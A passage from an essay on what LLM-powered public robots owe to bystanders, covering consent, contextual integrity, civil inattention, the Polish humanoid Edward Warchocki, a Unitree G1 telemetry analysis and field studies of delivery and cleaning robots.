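# What conversational robots owe to bystanders and people who never opted in

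## Who bystanders are and what a talking robot picks up

A conversational robot is a machine that shares a physical space with people and talks with them. Many newer ones use a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which composes a reply to nearly any sentence instead of picking one from a prepared list. Such robots now work in streets, shops, stations, museums and hospitals. A person who walks up to one and asks for directions is its user. Everyone else within its reach, sight or hearing is a bystander, who has not chosen to interact with it and may not have noticed it. The operator, the person or organisation that puts the robot there and is responsible for what it does, has obligations to both. The obligations to bystanders are harder to work out, because a bystander has agreed to nothing and usually has no chance to ask a question or object.

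*The Forgotten in HRI* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Sirkin, Abrams and colleagues, 2020), the outline of a one-day workshop, pointed out that research on human-robot interaction (HRI) had mostly studied people and robots in laboratories, and asked the field to include people who merely find themselves near a robot. It used the term "incidentally copresent persons", or InCoPs, with delivery robots on city streets as its working case. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space* (2026), a comparison of Germany and Japan, applies the term to passers-by and observers in places such as malls and stations. It argues that the usual models of technology acceptance fit InCoPs badly because those models assume a person who means to use the technology. It works instead with "existence acceptance", an InCoP's passive approval of a robot's presence in a shared space. This approval is limited, since a commuter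 may not mind a robot standing by the ticket machines but still mind very much if it transcribes her phone call.

In an invented example, 5,000 people pass a talking guide robot in a station hall every day, and 100 of them want its help. For each person the robot helps, 49 others pass who wanted nothing from it.

### Roles in a conversation

"User" and "bystander" describe a person's relation to the robot. Conversation has finer roles, and people move between them quickly. In his essay "Footing" (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished between kinds of hearers. Some have a recognised place in the talk, whether or not the speaker is addressing them at that moment. Others are only within earshot, and may overhear by accident or listen on purpose.

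The psychologist Herbert Clark made similar distinctions in *Using Language* (1996). The addressee is the person the speaker is talking to. A side participant belongs to the conversation but is not being addressed at that moment. An overhearer is outside the conversation. Clark divided overhearers into bystanders, in a narrower sense of the word, who are openly present, and eavesdroppers, who listen without the speaker knowing.

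In the invented station, Ana is crossing the hall with her brother and telling him about a hospital scan. Both are bystanders to the robot. Her brother stops and asks it for the Kraków platform, which makes him a user and makes Ana, who is standing beside him and free to join in, a side participant. The robot then asks Ana whether she needs the lift for her suitcase, which makes her the addressee, though she has still chosen nothing. When she answers, she becomes a user. She then turns and mutters to her brother that the robot has got the platform wrong. He is now her addressee, and the robot is an overhearer. The whole exchange takes less than a minute, and as they walk off she goes back to telling him about the scan.

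Muttered asides are ordinary behaviour. *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025), a study of visitors talking with a robot in a museum exhibition, found that bystanders regularly described to the main speaker what the robot was doing or responding to. They did so in side-sequences, short stretches of talk that left the robot out, in which people often called it "it" or "he". Speech not meant for the robot therefore comes from the user and the user's companions as well as from passing strangers. Software that assumes all nearby speech is addressed to the robot will make mistakes during normal use, so working out whom an utterance was for, known as addressee detection, is a separate problem.

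Clark's last distinction fits a robot awkwardly. People who see a stranger in earshot can lower their voices or change the subject. Ana can see the robot, but she cannot tell whether its microphones are on, whether a company on another continent is processing the sound, or whether anyone will read the transcript next week. Her position as a speaker is therefore close to that of someone with a hidden eavesdropper.

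### From a spoken sentence to a stored record

Suppose Ana says within range of the robot, "They found something on the scan, so I'm seeing Dr Nowak on Thursday." What happens to that sentence depends on how the operator built the system, but most talking robots follow the same series of steps.

A conversational robot samples sound continuously, commonly 16,000 times a second, because it would miss the first words if it switched its microphones on only after someone began to speak. With two or more microphones, it can also work out the direction of a voice from the tiny difference in when the sound reaches each one. According to *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot sold by the Chinese company Unitree Robotics, has two microphones, a depth camera that also records colour video, a laser scanner (lidar) that measures the shape of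 its surroundings, and a satellite positioning receiver. A robot with equipment like that picks up Ana's voice, her face and her way of walking, and the fact that she was in this place at this time with this companion. In a careful design, all of this stays in a short memory buffer on the robot, and new data overwrite it within seconds.

Speech detection comes next. A small program estimates whether each slice of sound, a few hundredths of a second long, contains speech. When speech begins, the program keeps the audio, usually with a fraction of a second from before the start, and it closes the segment after a pause. Because the program tests only for speech, it also picks up Ana's remark to her brother. Home assistants use a wake word to limit what they take in, but a guide robot for strangers can hardly count on one, because nobody in the hall knows it.

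A robot can pick up more speech from bystanders than from its users. In the same hypothetical example, suppose each of the 100 users talks to the robot for 30 seconds, and one in five of the other 4,900 people is talking while passing, with five seconds of that speech in range. The robot would then pick up 50 minutes of speech a day from users and about 82 minutes from bystanders.

The audio segment containing Ana's sentence then goes to either a speech recogniser or an audio language model. A speech recogniser turns it into text. If the system then deletes the audio, her voice is gone, but the text still includes the scan, the doctor's name and the day, often with a time stamp and a label such as "speaker 2". If two people talk at once, the recogniser may merge Ana's words with her brother's question. An audio language model takes the sound itself as input, so it also receives tone, accent,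 a shaky voice and the quieter conversation behind the main speaker. Either program may run on the robot or on a rented server. If it runs on a server, the recording of Ana's voice leaves the building before the system has determined whether she was talking to the robot.

The language model then receives a prompt made up of the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the new words, sometimes with a camera image. For many robots, this step happens on a remote server. The humanoid Sophia, for example, sends each question to a cloud server running several language models, which causes a noticeable lag before it responds (The New Yorker, 2026). A language model by itself keeps nothing between requests, so the robot's software resends the conversation history each time. Once Ana's sentence is in that history, the software sends it to the server with every later turn until it is cleared.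 The reply comes back as text and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud, so everyone near the loudspeaker can hear any private details it contains.

Finally, operators keep transcripts to find faults, and sometimes audio to check the transcripts. The company that hosts the model may also keep requests for a period under its own terms. A robot with a long-term memory writes selected facts to a database meant to last beyond the conversation. Ana's sentence may therefore exist in three or four places controlled by different firms, and deleting it from one doesn't delete it from the others.

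What a robot picks up sometimes goes to other people. *NarraGuide* (2025) tested a language-model robot that let remote visitors tour a museum, and those visitors saw bystanders through its camera. The robot carried a notice that a research recording was in progress, and most bystanders who noticed the robot walked away without interacting. Seven remote visitors enjoyed encountering bystanders, while others found that people got in the way of the exhibits. One remote visitor worried that bystanders would hear her non-native speech through the robot.

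### What the language model changes

A robot with a fixed script can have the same microphones and record just as much, but it can do less with the sound. A scripted guide matches speech against a list of words, perhaps "platform", "tickets", "toilets" and "exit". Ana's sentence about Dr Nowak matches nothing, so the software discards it or plays "Please repeat your question". If she had said "platform", the robot might have interrupted her with directions, which would have been annoying but revealed nothing private.

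A language model can interpret the whole sentence. It can infer that Ana has a medical appointment and probably a worrying result, and it can do this in dozens of languages, so speaking Vietnamese in a Polish station offers less privacy than it once did. While the sentence remains in the conversation history, the model may make a kind remark about Thursday in front of a queue of strangers, or answer truthfully when the next user asks what the woman with the suitcase was talking about. Either can happen without anyone programming it, because the model composes its replies from everything in its input.

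Language models also make stored recordings easier to search. A year of audio from a station hall used to be nearly useless because no one would listen to it all. With transcripts and a language model, an employee can within minutes list every conversation that mentioned a hospital or a particular surname. The same ability to interpret speech could also protect people, since a model that can tell a remark between family members from a request to the robot could ignore the remark. Whether it does depends on its training and the software around it.

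### Edward Warchocki

The most famous talking robot on European streets in 2026 is probably Edward Warchocki, or Edek. Its body is a Unitree G1, 132 centimetres tall. Its owners, the Polish IT entrepreneurs Bartosz Idzik and Radosław Grzelaczyk, paid about $25,000 for it, according to the Financial Times article *Humanoid robot chases wild boars off the streets of Warsaw*. Grzelaczyk also co-founded MERA Robotics, a Polish distributor of Unitree robots. He had gone to China the year before to study the humanoid business, according to Xinhua's *Chinese humanoid robots gain popularity among global partners* (2026), and his team then combined the Chinese hardware with its own software.

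The language model came with that software. Grzelaczyk told the Financial Times that it gives Edek "a completely autonomous way of communicating with people", and that a database builds up the robot's memory. He added that the owners never know exactly what it will say and that it can feel the emotions of the person it is talking to. There is no reason to take the claim about feeling literally, but software that adapts to an angry or frustrated speaker has to estimate the speaker's mood, which is also personal information. ThePrint's *Poland's newest influencer is a robot. He's chasing boars, speaking in Parliament* (2026) adds that the robot is linked to a local AI model and broader sources of information. None of this shows where a passer-by's words go or how long the database holds them.

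Edward walks less independently than it talks. ThePrint, citing the broadcaster TVP World, reports that in public the team stays close and keeps the robot under manual control for safety. Anyone who objects to Edward can therefore complain to someone within a few metres, which the people in the invented station hall might not be able to do.

The public record gives no clear picture of how people reacted to Edward before it could speak, which would have been a useful comparison. The first video, posted on 21 February 2026, already shows the robot ordering food at a McDonald's. Press reports do allow a rough comparison between people who watched it and people who talked with it. When a stadium screen showed Edward to 20,000 football fans, hundreds of children began shouting its name, according to Grzelaczyk. The April video in which it chases wild boars through Warsaw drew a more mixed response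 online. Polskie Radio's *Robot chases wild boars in Warsaw* (2026) records delight at the robot's agility, doubts about whether the stunt had serious value, and worry that stressed animals could cause accidents.

Grzelaczyk, who rents the robot out for promotions, told TVP World that older people love talking with it and are delighted to have lived to see such machines in the streets. In March the robot held a press conference in the Polish parliament, where it discussed higher pay for the building's security guards with lawmakers. Most of the warm accounts of the public's reaction come from Grzelaczyk, and they leave out the people who crossed the road to avoid the robot.

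### What Unitree robots send out

The most detailed evidence about the data comes from a different G1. Mayoral-Vilches, of the robot security company Alias Robotics, and his colleagues examined their own unit. On 9 September 2025 they captured ten minutes of its telemetry, the status reports that a machine sends to its maker. The robot sent messages of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds to servers that they identify as Chinese, without notifying the user. The messages contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of each joint, a list of active services, and processor and memory load, but no bystander's voice or face.

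The summaries of the work claim much more than the inspection confirmed. The abstract of the full technical report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), describes connections that transmit audio and visual data. In the body of the shorter paper, though, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their limited inspection did not let them confirm surveillance through the microphones and cameras. They did find the channels for it. The voice service continuously captures sound and passes it around the robot's internal network without any sign to people nearby, and the robot has software for streaming video to the cloud.

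The traffic figures also need care. Mayoral-Vilches counts about 215,000 bytes sent to the two telemetry servers in the ten minutes, or under 3 kilobits per second. He also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second to the main server alone, which would total about 77 million bytes. These figures cannot both be correct averages for the same capture. If the byte count is correct, the traffic was too small to include video and barely enough for usable sound. It could still have included text, since ten minutes of transcribed talk fits into roughly ten kilobytes. The count also leaves out a separate chat service with its own connection to an outside server, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe as a possible route for conversation transcripts. That connection matters more to bystanders than the joint temperatures do, but there is little evidence of what it carries.

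Both papers promote Alias Robotics' own security software as the remedy, which is a reason to read their stronger language with some caution. But they are not entirely critical, and Mayoral-Vilches calls the G1's security architecture probably the most elaborate yet seen in a commercial robot.

In August 2026, Spider's Web's *Edward Warchocki to idealny szpieg. Luka pokazuje, jakie ryzyko stwarzają chińskie roboty* (2026) reported two flaws in another model, Unitree's four-legged Go2. One of them allowed an outsider to run programs on the robot with full privileges. The two researchers who described the flaws say that Unitree's security team confirmed and reproduced them, and the company has patched some of the problems. Someone with that much control could presumably also access a robot's cameras and microphones. The tests were on the Go2, not on Edward, the robot described as an ideal spy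 in the headline. The article's scenario of a worm spreading from robot to robot is a commentator's conjecture.

Suspicion of Edward itself peaked that same month over its visit to the naval port at Świnoujście. The Polish navy published a clip of the robot advertising a parade, then removed the clip after an online outcry (Rzeczpospolita, *Chiński robot w porcie polskiej Marynarki Wojennej*, 2026). Deputy defence minister Cezary Tomczyk said somebody had evidently lacked caution (WP Wiadomości, *Wpuścili chińskiego robota do portu Wojska Polskiego. MON reaguje*, 2026). A naval spokesman answered that the robot had stayed in a designated spot with no access to restricted zones (WP Wiadomości, *Chiński robot w porcie. Rzecznik marynarki komentuje*, 2026).

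A column in Niezalezna.pl, *Chiński robot nie przeszkadza*, went furthest, arguing that the scanner, cameras and microphones record the layout and routine of the base and give a foreign intelligence service a finished product. WP Tech's *Gość z "czarnej listy" USA w porcie marynarki RP. Powiązany z Chinami* (2026) cited a Reuters report from June that the Pentagon had put Unitree on a list. The worry has some basis, because the robot has these sensors and the G1 in the security test did send telemetry. But none of these accounts shows that Edward sent a recording of anyone to China. MERA's software might close some of the manufacturer's channels or open new ones, and a capture from another owner's robot doesn't show which.

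Information about the public is also collected or spread in two ways that don't involve spying. First, ThePrint reports that MERA uses its website to invite companies to use its robots as "walking sensors" and make money from data on foot traffic and behaviour patterns, though this does not establish that Edward has collected such data. Second, people appear in videos of the robot. Edward became famous for riding buses and visiting supermarkets, and its owners counted more than 1.5 billion views in 45 days. By August the total was four billion, according to Τσαβαλος (2026), in *Το ρομπότ που έγινε αστέρας των social media στην Πολωνία*. A shopper who appears in one of those clips has a far larger audience than data on a telemetry server would, and one of the robot's minders may well have filmed her on a phone.

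## What is owed to people who never agreed

The easiest way to justify recording a stranger, or going up and talking to one, is to say that the stranger agreed. Accounts of consent differ in detail, but most require four things. The person must know what she is agreeing to, be free to refuse without serious penalty, be competent to decide, and express her decision, such as by signing a form or saying yes. A patient who signs while heavily sedated has expressed a decision she wasn't competent to make. An employee who accepts a camera above his desk because his boss would otherwise fire him knows what he is agreeing to, but he isn't free to refuse. Consent also covers only what the person understood she was agreeing to, and she can usually withdraw it.

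In the invented station, the 100 people a day who ask the robot something come close to meeting these conditions, at least for the conversation, though they have probably not agreed to have the transcript kept for a year. The other 4,900 have agreed to nothing. Ana, crossing the hall with her brother, doesn't know whether the microphones are on, and walking past the robot doesn't show that she has decided anything about it. The only sure way for her to refuse is to stay out of range, which may mean leaving the hall and missing her train. Some of the people around her are drunk or confused, and some are small children, who cannot give consent at all.

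Asking 5,000 people a day for consent, at ten seconds each, would take a robot nearly 14 hours. The robot would also have to approach people who may not want to be approached. It has to detect a person before it can ask, and it has to process their voice to learn that the answer is no. To avoid asking again when the person comes back, it also has to recognise them, so the operator would have to store something about their face or clothes.

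### Substitutes for asking

Operators who can't ask everyone for consent need another basis for what they do, and one old candidate is the consent a person gives by entering a place. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people tacitly consent to a government's laws by enjoying any part of its territory, even by travelling freely on the highway. A station operator could similarly argue that everyone knows stations have cameras, loudspeakers, staff and now sometimes robots, and that people accept all this by coming in.

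David Hume answered this kind of argument in "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He wrote that a man carried onto a ship asleep does not freely consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard when his only way out is to jump into the ocean. Ana's position is less desperate, but she does need the train. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons worked out when silence can express consent. His example is a chairman who announces a new meeting time and asks for objections. Silence counts as consent there because everyone knows there is a question to answer, has time to object, and can do so easily and without terrible consequences. Ana's silence does not meet the first of these conditions, because nobody in the station hall has asked her anything.

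A defender of the robot can make the weaker claim that people in public must expect others to see and hear them. This is true, but they can reasonably expect only the kinds of seeing and hearing they are used to. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) explains the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that being in a public place does not mean "anything goes" with a person's information.

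Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis gave an older reason to distrust implied agreements in *The Right to Privacy* (1890). Courts had protected people from misuse of their portraits by reading an unspoken promise into the contract between sitter and photographer. Warren and Brandeis thought that a judge who implied such a promise was really declaring that morality and general convenience demanded the rule. Once cameras could photograph people who had not sat for a portrait, there was no contract in which to imply a promise. An operator who treats Ana's walk across the hall as consent uses the same fiction against the person being recorded, whereas the courts used it to protect the person photographed. The operator has judged the recording acceptable and attributed that judgement to Ana.

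Notice with an opt-out is more honest, because people are actually asked. A sign at the entrance can say what the robot records, a line on the floor can mark its range, and a button or a gesture can let people refuse. But most people in a hurry won't read the sign, and people who wanted nothing from the robot have to do the work of refusing. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, adds that "notice and choice" is merely procedural. Any practice passes, whatever its substance, as long as people receive notice and can refuse. By that standard, a robot's operator could sell overheard conversations to advertisers if a sign announced it and people could opt out.

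This shows that notice isn't enough, though it still helps. Ana can lower her voice only if she knows a machine may be listening. Notice matters less when the robot keeps nothing by default, because a person who misses the sign loses very little.

Another substitute is hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if asked under fair conditions. Doctors rely on something like it when they treat an unconscious patient. Ronald Dworkin objected in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. An operator is also likely to assume that bystanders would agree. Even if 95% of the 4,900 would say yes, 245 people a day would say no, and the majority can't consent for them.

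The thought experiment is more useful as a test of fairness. Suppose Ana knows how the system works but doesn't know whether she will need the robot tomorrow or just walk past it. She might well accept a robot that discards overheard speech within seconds and reject one that stores it. That would be a good reason to build the first kind, but it would not show that any actual passer-by had agreed to it.

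Finally, a city or a site owner may give permission on everyone's behalf. The station company can let the robot use its floor, just as it lets a coffee stall use it. As Nissenbaum points out, permission to use information need not always come from the person it concerns. A parent may consent for a child, and a judge may issue a warrant. But a judge in the United States needs probable cause to issue the warrant and doesn't profit from the search. A station owner who collects rent from the robot's operator is less independent. The owner also has no authority over what Ana tells her brother, so cannot give it to a commercial service or to researchers testing a robot on the public.

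One argument for such permission is that shared spaces could hardly function if each person could veto everything in them. Nobody asks every pedestrian about a new bus route, and an elected council that can be voted out is a reasonable body to decide. Local authorities also tend to know how a place works. *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, by Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves, describes self-driving shuttle buses that kept blocking the road near a school while parents dropped off their children, until the operators moved the start of the service to after the morning rush. The paper recommends close contact with local authorities and groups to anticipate such events. Permission from a city or an owner can therefore settle where and when a robot runs, but it is a poor basis for recording what people say.

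### Claims that do not depend on agreement

If most bystanders can't consent, an operator has to know what it may do to people who haven't. Warren and Brandeis gave one answer when they argued for a right "to be let alone", a phrase they took from Judge Thomas Cooley. Their immediate worry was newspapers and instantaneous photographs. They noticed that courts already stopped people from publishing others' private letters and diaries, even worthless ones, and concluded that the law was protecting something other than literary property. If a man's diary records that he and his wife dined apart one evening, the law protects that domestic fact. They thought the same protection should cover conversation and facial expressions.

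They held that this right applies against everyone and doesn't depend on a contract. Their example is a person who receives a letter he never asked for. He promises the sender nothing by opening it, but he still may not publish it. The operator of a robot that picks up Ana's remark about her scan is in much the same position.

The right does not cover matters of public interest, and it ends when the person publishes the facts or consents to their publication. Warren and Brandeis also expected the law to ignore most spoken gossip because the injury would usually be trifling. That limit now looks dated, because a conversation log lasts until somebody deletes it, while gossip in 1890 faded as people forgot it. Their argument is mainly about publication, so it applies less easily to a company that stores Ana's words and shows them to no one. It also offers little to a person who doesn't want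 a machine to pester her.

In *Behavior in Public Places* (1963), Goffman described a norm that covers pestering, which he called civil inattention. A person glances at a stranger long enough to show that she has noticed him, then withdraws her attention to show that he is not a target of special curiosity. *The social organization of (in-)attention* (Bergmann and Peräkylä, 2024) explains that the norm rules out both ignoring strangers and staring at them. People also try to keep others at a distance, for example by turning their bodies away, avoiding eye contact and busying themselves with their phones in an airport waiting area. CityLab (2012) reported that a Yale researcher spent two years riding public transport to document such rules of "social disengagement".

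Mervyn Horgan's *Urban interaction ritual* offers some evidence of what happens when people break the norm. It draws on 326 interviews in Canada's most urbanised region, each about the participant's latest encounter with a rude stranger. In 229 of them (70%), the stranger had directed unwelcome attention at a particular person, for example with an unsolicited comment. The other 97 involved general carelessness, such as shoving in a crowd. Participants were 27 on average, and two thirds were women. Because the interviewers asked only about rude encounters, operators can't use the 70% to estimate how often a stranger's approach gives offence. Horgan also classes giving directions as civil attention and counts ignoring a request for help among the possible incivilities, so a robot that stayed silent when someone asked it for directions would also break the norm.

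Roboticists have started to borrow the idea. *Towards Civil Inattention through Gaze for Social Robot Navigation Scenarios* (Garcia, Gallo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a delivery robot that looks at an approaching person, waits for the person to look back, and then looks away. If the person doesn't look back, the robot slows down and leaves more room. Racca, a member of the team, writes in *First peek into research on Civil Inattention for Service Robots!* that they want to avoid the "death stare" with which some service robots show that they have seen someone. The proposal has no test results yet, and its designers expect difficulties with groups.

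A person who looks away has usually started to attend to something else, but a talking robot can turn its head away while its microphones and a second camera keep recording. The polite gesture then falsely reassures Ana. If an operator wants the robot to look inattentive, the software should actually stop processing what she says.

Civil inattention also varies. Bergmann and Peräkylä describe it as a modern, urban norm and contrast city dwellers with members of small communities, who look at strangers with curiosity or anxiety. Civil inattention is a sensible default in a big railway station, but perhaps less so in a village shop.

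### One remark, two flows of information

Nissenbaum's theory, contextual integrity, covers the stored data that Goffman's norm leaves out. She defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, meaning a flow that fits the legitimate norms of its social setting. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* explains the theory with the example of medical records. Most people don't mind if their doctor shares their records with another doctor, but they would object if the doctor sold the records to a marketing company. Someone new learns about the patient in both cases, so secrecy doesn't explain the difference.

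Nissenbaum judges an information flow by specifying five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which it passes, such as consent, confidence or legal compulsion). PrivaCI's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* adds an earlier step, identifying the context. Nissenbaum warns against treating contexts as places. When Ana tells her brother at a railway station, "They found something on the scan, so I'm seeing Dr Nowak on Thursday," the context is a family conversation about health, not the station.

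| Parameter | Ana tells her brother | The robot sends the remark to a server |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana and, to a small extent, Dr Nowak | The same |
| Sender | Ana | The operator, by means of the robot |
| Recipient | Her brother | The operator, the company hosting the model, possibly a later user |
| Information type | A scan result and an appointment | The same, with the time, the place, perhaps her voice, and anything the model infers |
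| Transmission principle | In confidence between relatives | Automatic capture without her knowledge, then storage on the companies' terms |

Four of the five values have changed. A commuter who walks past and overhears the word "scan" is also an unintended recipient, but Ana knows about that risk and can see him. Nissenbaum makes this point against people who defend cameras because anyone in public is visible anyway. A camera removes reciprocity, because its subjects can no longer see who is watching them. She adds that ten people seeing the contents of a shopping cart on ten occasions is different from one party recording and storing those contents.

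A changed flow breaks the existing norm, but for Nissenbaum this only creates a presumption against it, since some new flows are beneficial. She then weighs the interests of everyone affected, then ethical and political values, and then the purposes of the context. Her example of the last is medicine, where patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their health and other people's. Storing Ana's remark might help the operator improve its speech recognition, but it exposes her to embarrassment and perhaps to an employer's or insurer's curiosity, and it makes a public hall a worse place for relatives to talk. The case for storing her words is weak, because the operator could collect practice speech from willing users instead.

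Nissenbaum does not regard every collection of data as a violation. If the robot holds the sound for a few seconds to work out whether Ana was speaking to it, and then deletes the sound, no new person or company learns anything, so this flow seems acceptable. If Ana tells the robot that she has just had an operation and needs the lift, it can properly use that fact to choose a route without stairs, but not send it to a pharmacy's advertising department.

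Privacy protections should also cover what software infers about people. Nissenbaum discusses how the retailer Target used purchase data to identify pregnant customers. In her view, being allowed to hold a customer's shopping history doesn't entitle a company to know about a pregnancy, and there may even be a case for restricting the purchase data because of what it reveals. By the same reasoning, a video of Ana walking needs the same protection as medical information once software can use it to detect an illness.

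The theory has weaknesses, some of which Nissenbaum acknowledges. Critics may say that established norms merely suit the powerful, and she replies that her method of evaluation should expose such cases. Talking robots have few settled norms yet, so two careful people may fill in the table the same way and still disagree about the verdict. Her five parameters also leave out what the recipient does with the information. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged her to add use as a sixth, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. The addition matters for robots because an engineer might use a log to repair a microphone while a sales department uses the same log to profile travellers.

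### The case for a sociable robot

A robot that followed all of this might never speak to anyone, and it would then be of little use. Strangers already see, hear and address one another in public, and they often enjoy it. In *The Cosmopolitan Canopy*, the sociologist Elijah Anderson describes a crowded indoor market in Philadelphia where scraps of overheard conversation give people of different backgrounds an opening to talk, joke or share a story. If a woman nearby hears Ana wondering about the lift and tells her it is round the corner, few people would say she has invaded Ana's privacy.

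A robot that always waits to be spoken to will miss some of the people it could help most. A blind traveller can't see it or read its sign, and a visitor from Hanoi has no reason to guess that it speaks Vietnamese. The robot can also help bystanders who never speak to it. If it answers simple questions, the queue at the ticket office gets shorter, and Ana benefits when it tells her brother the right platform.

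Robots can give residents pleasure too. *Inconsequential Encounters* (Dobrosovestnova, 2025), a study of Starship delivery robots in Tallinn, found that the robots fostered pride in the community and that some people helped them voluntarily. People could see such help as care, as work or as an unnecessary dependency. The third view has some merit. *Encountering autonomous robots on public streets* (2023) found that delivery robots get through the streets because people do practical work to accommodate them. Somebody who steps off the pavement to let one pass is doing the delivery company a small unpaid favour.

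These points count heavily against a ban on speaking first. Nobody in a station has a right never to be spoken to, and a short greeting that people can ignore is a small imposition. The same points do much less to justify storing overheard speech. Strangers in the Philadelphia market who pick up on a conversation do so openly, in front of people who can answer back or turn away, and they don't keep a transcript.

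### What differs when the stranger is a machine

A station robot can fairly be held to a higher standard than a nosy passenger on a bench, because what it overhears can be stored and linked. The passenger remembers the gist of a few conversations and soon forgets most of them. The robot, on the earlier assumptions, picks up about 82 minutes of bystanders' speech a day, or roughly 500 hours a year. If the operator keeps that speech, staff can connect Ana's remark on Monday with her return on Thursday. Several robots can also feed the same database.

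Few people object when a shop assistant greets them, even though the assistant wants to sell them something, so the commercial purpose matters less than it might seem. But a business that can earn money from recordings has a lasting reason to keep them and find new uses for them, a reason the passenger on the bench normally lacks.

The passenger is exposed in the same way as Ana. She can hear his phone calls, and if she gives him a sharp look or tells him to mind his own business, he may feel ashamed. A sharp look has no effect on a robot, and its operator may be in another city. Bystanders therefore can't keep a robot in order the way strangers usually do with each other, so the operator has to provide a substitute, such as a reliable way to make the robot stop and a person who deals with complaints.

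In some respects, a robot can protect bystanders' privacy better than a human listener can. A passenger can't choose to forget what he overheard, but software can delete it within seconds, and an engineer can check that it did. A well-designed robot also won't repeat what it heard about Ana. An operator can therefore hold a robot to stricter rules than anyone could expect a person to follow, often without giving up much. A robot that stores nothing avoids most of the objections to recording and memory, although it can still bother thousands of people a day.

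### A working list of duties

Each duty in the first list is firm in the sense that at least one of the accounts above supports it, none opposes it, and a sociable robot could fulfill it and still be useful.

- The operator deletes what bystanders say to one another as soon as the software can tell that the words were not for the robot, and does not pass them on or repeat them.
- When a person refuses, turns away or ignores the robot, it stops, and it does not follow her or try again.
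- Refusing costs people nothing they came for. They can cross the hall and catch their trains without dealing with the robot.
- The robot's appearance and behaviour do not mislead people about whether it is listening or recording.
- A named person or organisation answers for the robot, and bystanders can find out who it is.

Reasonable people who accept all of these can still disagree about the following.

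- May the robot speak first to someone who has shown no interest? One greeting is a small matter, but 4,900 unwanted greetings a day may not be.
- May it use an overheard remark to help the speaker, as the woman near the lift did? The case is stronger in an emergency.
- May the operator keep statistics about passers-by, such as how many stop and where? Much depends on what it does with them and whether anyone could trace them back to a person.
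- How far should pedestrians have to step aside, wait or lend a hand so that the robot can do its job?

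## What people do when they meet a robot in public

Researchers have watched people step aside for robots, wait for them and sometimes help them in streets, malls, an airport and a church. These field studies are the best evidence an operator has before choosing a site. Most are small, and most describe the people who interacted with the robot much more fully than those who only wanted to get past it.

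### Walking past and giving way

For *Encountering autonomous robots on public streets*, two researchers filmed Starship delivery robots, knee-high boxes on six wheels, for three days in the English towns of Milton Keynes and Northampton. A third observed similar robots for a week in Tallinn. The researchers ordered some of the deliveries themselves and followed the robot on foot with a phone and an action camera. They then studied parts of the 12 hours of video moment by moment to see how people on the street adjusted to the robots.

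Most passers-by hardly looked at the robots as they made room for them. Two people walking side by side moved into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. A restaurant worker putting out traffic cones pulled in his trolley and waited for the robot to pass before placing the next cone. A window cleaner stopped work to open a gap, said "hurry up", and gave the slow robot a little kick. According to the paper, making room for a robot does not imply accepting it, as the kick illustrates. One pedestrian almost fell over a robot that braked for no visible reason, and the same thing happened to the researchers.

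For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) walked alongside delivery robots in Seoul for a week at each of two sites. The robots had been running there for more than a year, so the novelty had largely worn off. People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely gave way to them. To clear a path, a robot sounded a car horn or played a polite female voice saying the words in the paper's title.

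One site was in a central area with about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day, where people walked fast, looking ahead or at their phones. Few of them noticed a knee-high robot until they had almost reached it, and almost nobody stopped to look. The other site was a new district of offices and housing on the edge of the city, where people often paused to watch, and some opened the lids of parked robots. Cheon and Shin call their findings partial, since their paper is mainly about the method. Even so, an operator who tested a station robot in the quieter district would learn little about how people would respond to it at rush hour.

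In August 2023, cameras in a pedestrian underpass in Ulm, Germany, filmed people passing two autonomous cleaning robots. Of the 498 people in about two hours of video, 91% looked at the robot and 55% changed their path. The larger robot, about 1.5 metres tall, led 64% of people to change course, compared with 48% for the smaller one, which was just under a metre tall. The path-change figures are rough because two people coding the same clips often disagreed about who had changed path. They also depend on what counts as a change. Observers of a similar robot at a train station counted only about one person in four as evading it, but they might have classed some of the small swerves in Ulm as ignoring the robot.

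Researchers also study these encounters by provoking them. A field study of more than 300 incidental outdoor encounters, presented at the 2022 robotics conference RO-MAN, used breaching experiments, which deliberately upset an everyday expectation to see how people make sense of what happens. This method is good for learning what people take a robot to be, but poor for estimating how often they would have reacted if left alone.

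For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two cleaning robots for six hours in a large European airport, the closest match to a station hall. In one scene, a robot stopped in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child. They all stopped too, unsure whether it was letting them pass. When they walked around it, it started again, and the mother had to pull the child along to get clear. In another scene, a robot drove towards the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. Outside the toilets, a robot came between travellers and their bags, then stopped in front of the door.

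The airport also filled and emptied in waves. A robot cleaning beside a closed gate got stuck among disembarking passengers moments after a plane arrived, and a supervisor drove it away. Brown and colleagues chose 40 fragments for close analysis because they were interesting or typical, so the study doesn't show how often such incidents happen. They acknowledge that the delays were short and that the robots mostly avoided collisions. But they worry that small frustrations accumulate, and that cleaning staff did a lot of unnoticed work to supervise and rescue the machines.

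Abe and Colombino (2024) searched video from an office building for signs that people and delivery robots acknowledged each other, as strangers do. They found very little mutual engagement, although people often seemed at first glance to treat the robots as social agents. A passer-by who adjusts to a robot generally gets no acknowledgement in return, which may partly explain why the halts in the airport were so confusing.

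### Stopping, helping and talking

*Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is unusually useful because it estimates how many people walked past the robot. The researchers staged a scene on a university campus in Sydney in which a robot marked "on delivery" seemed unable to decide whether it could cross a puddle with leaves in it. Anyone who bent down and looked through a pair of lenses on the robot could read about the problem and tell the robot to go ahead.

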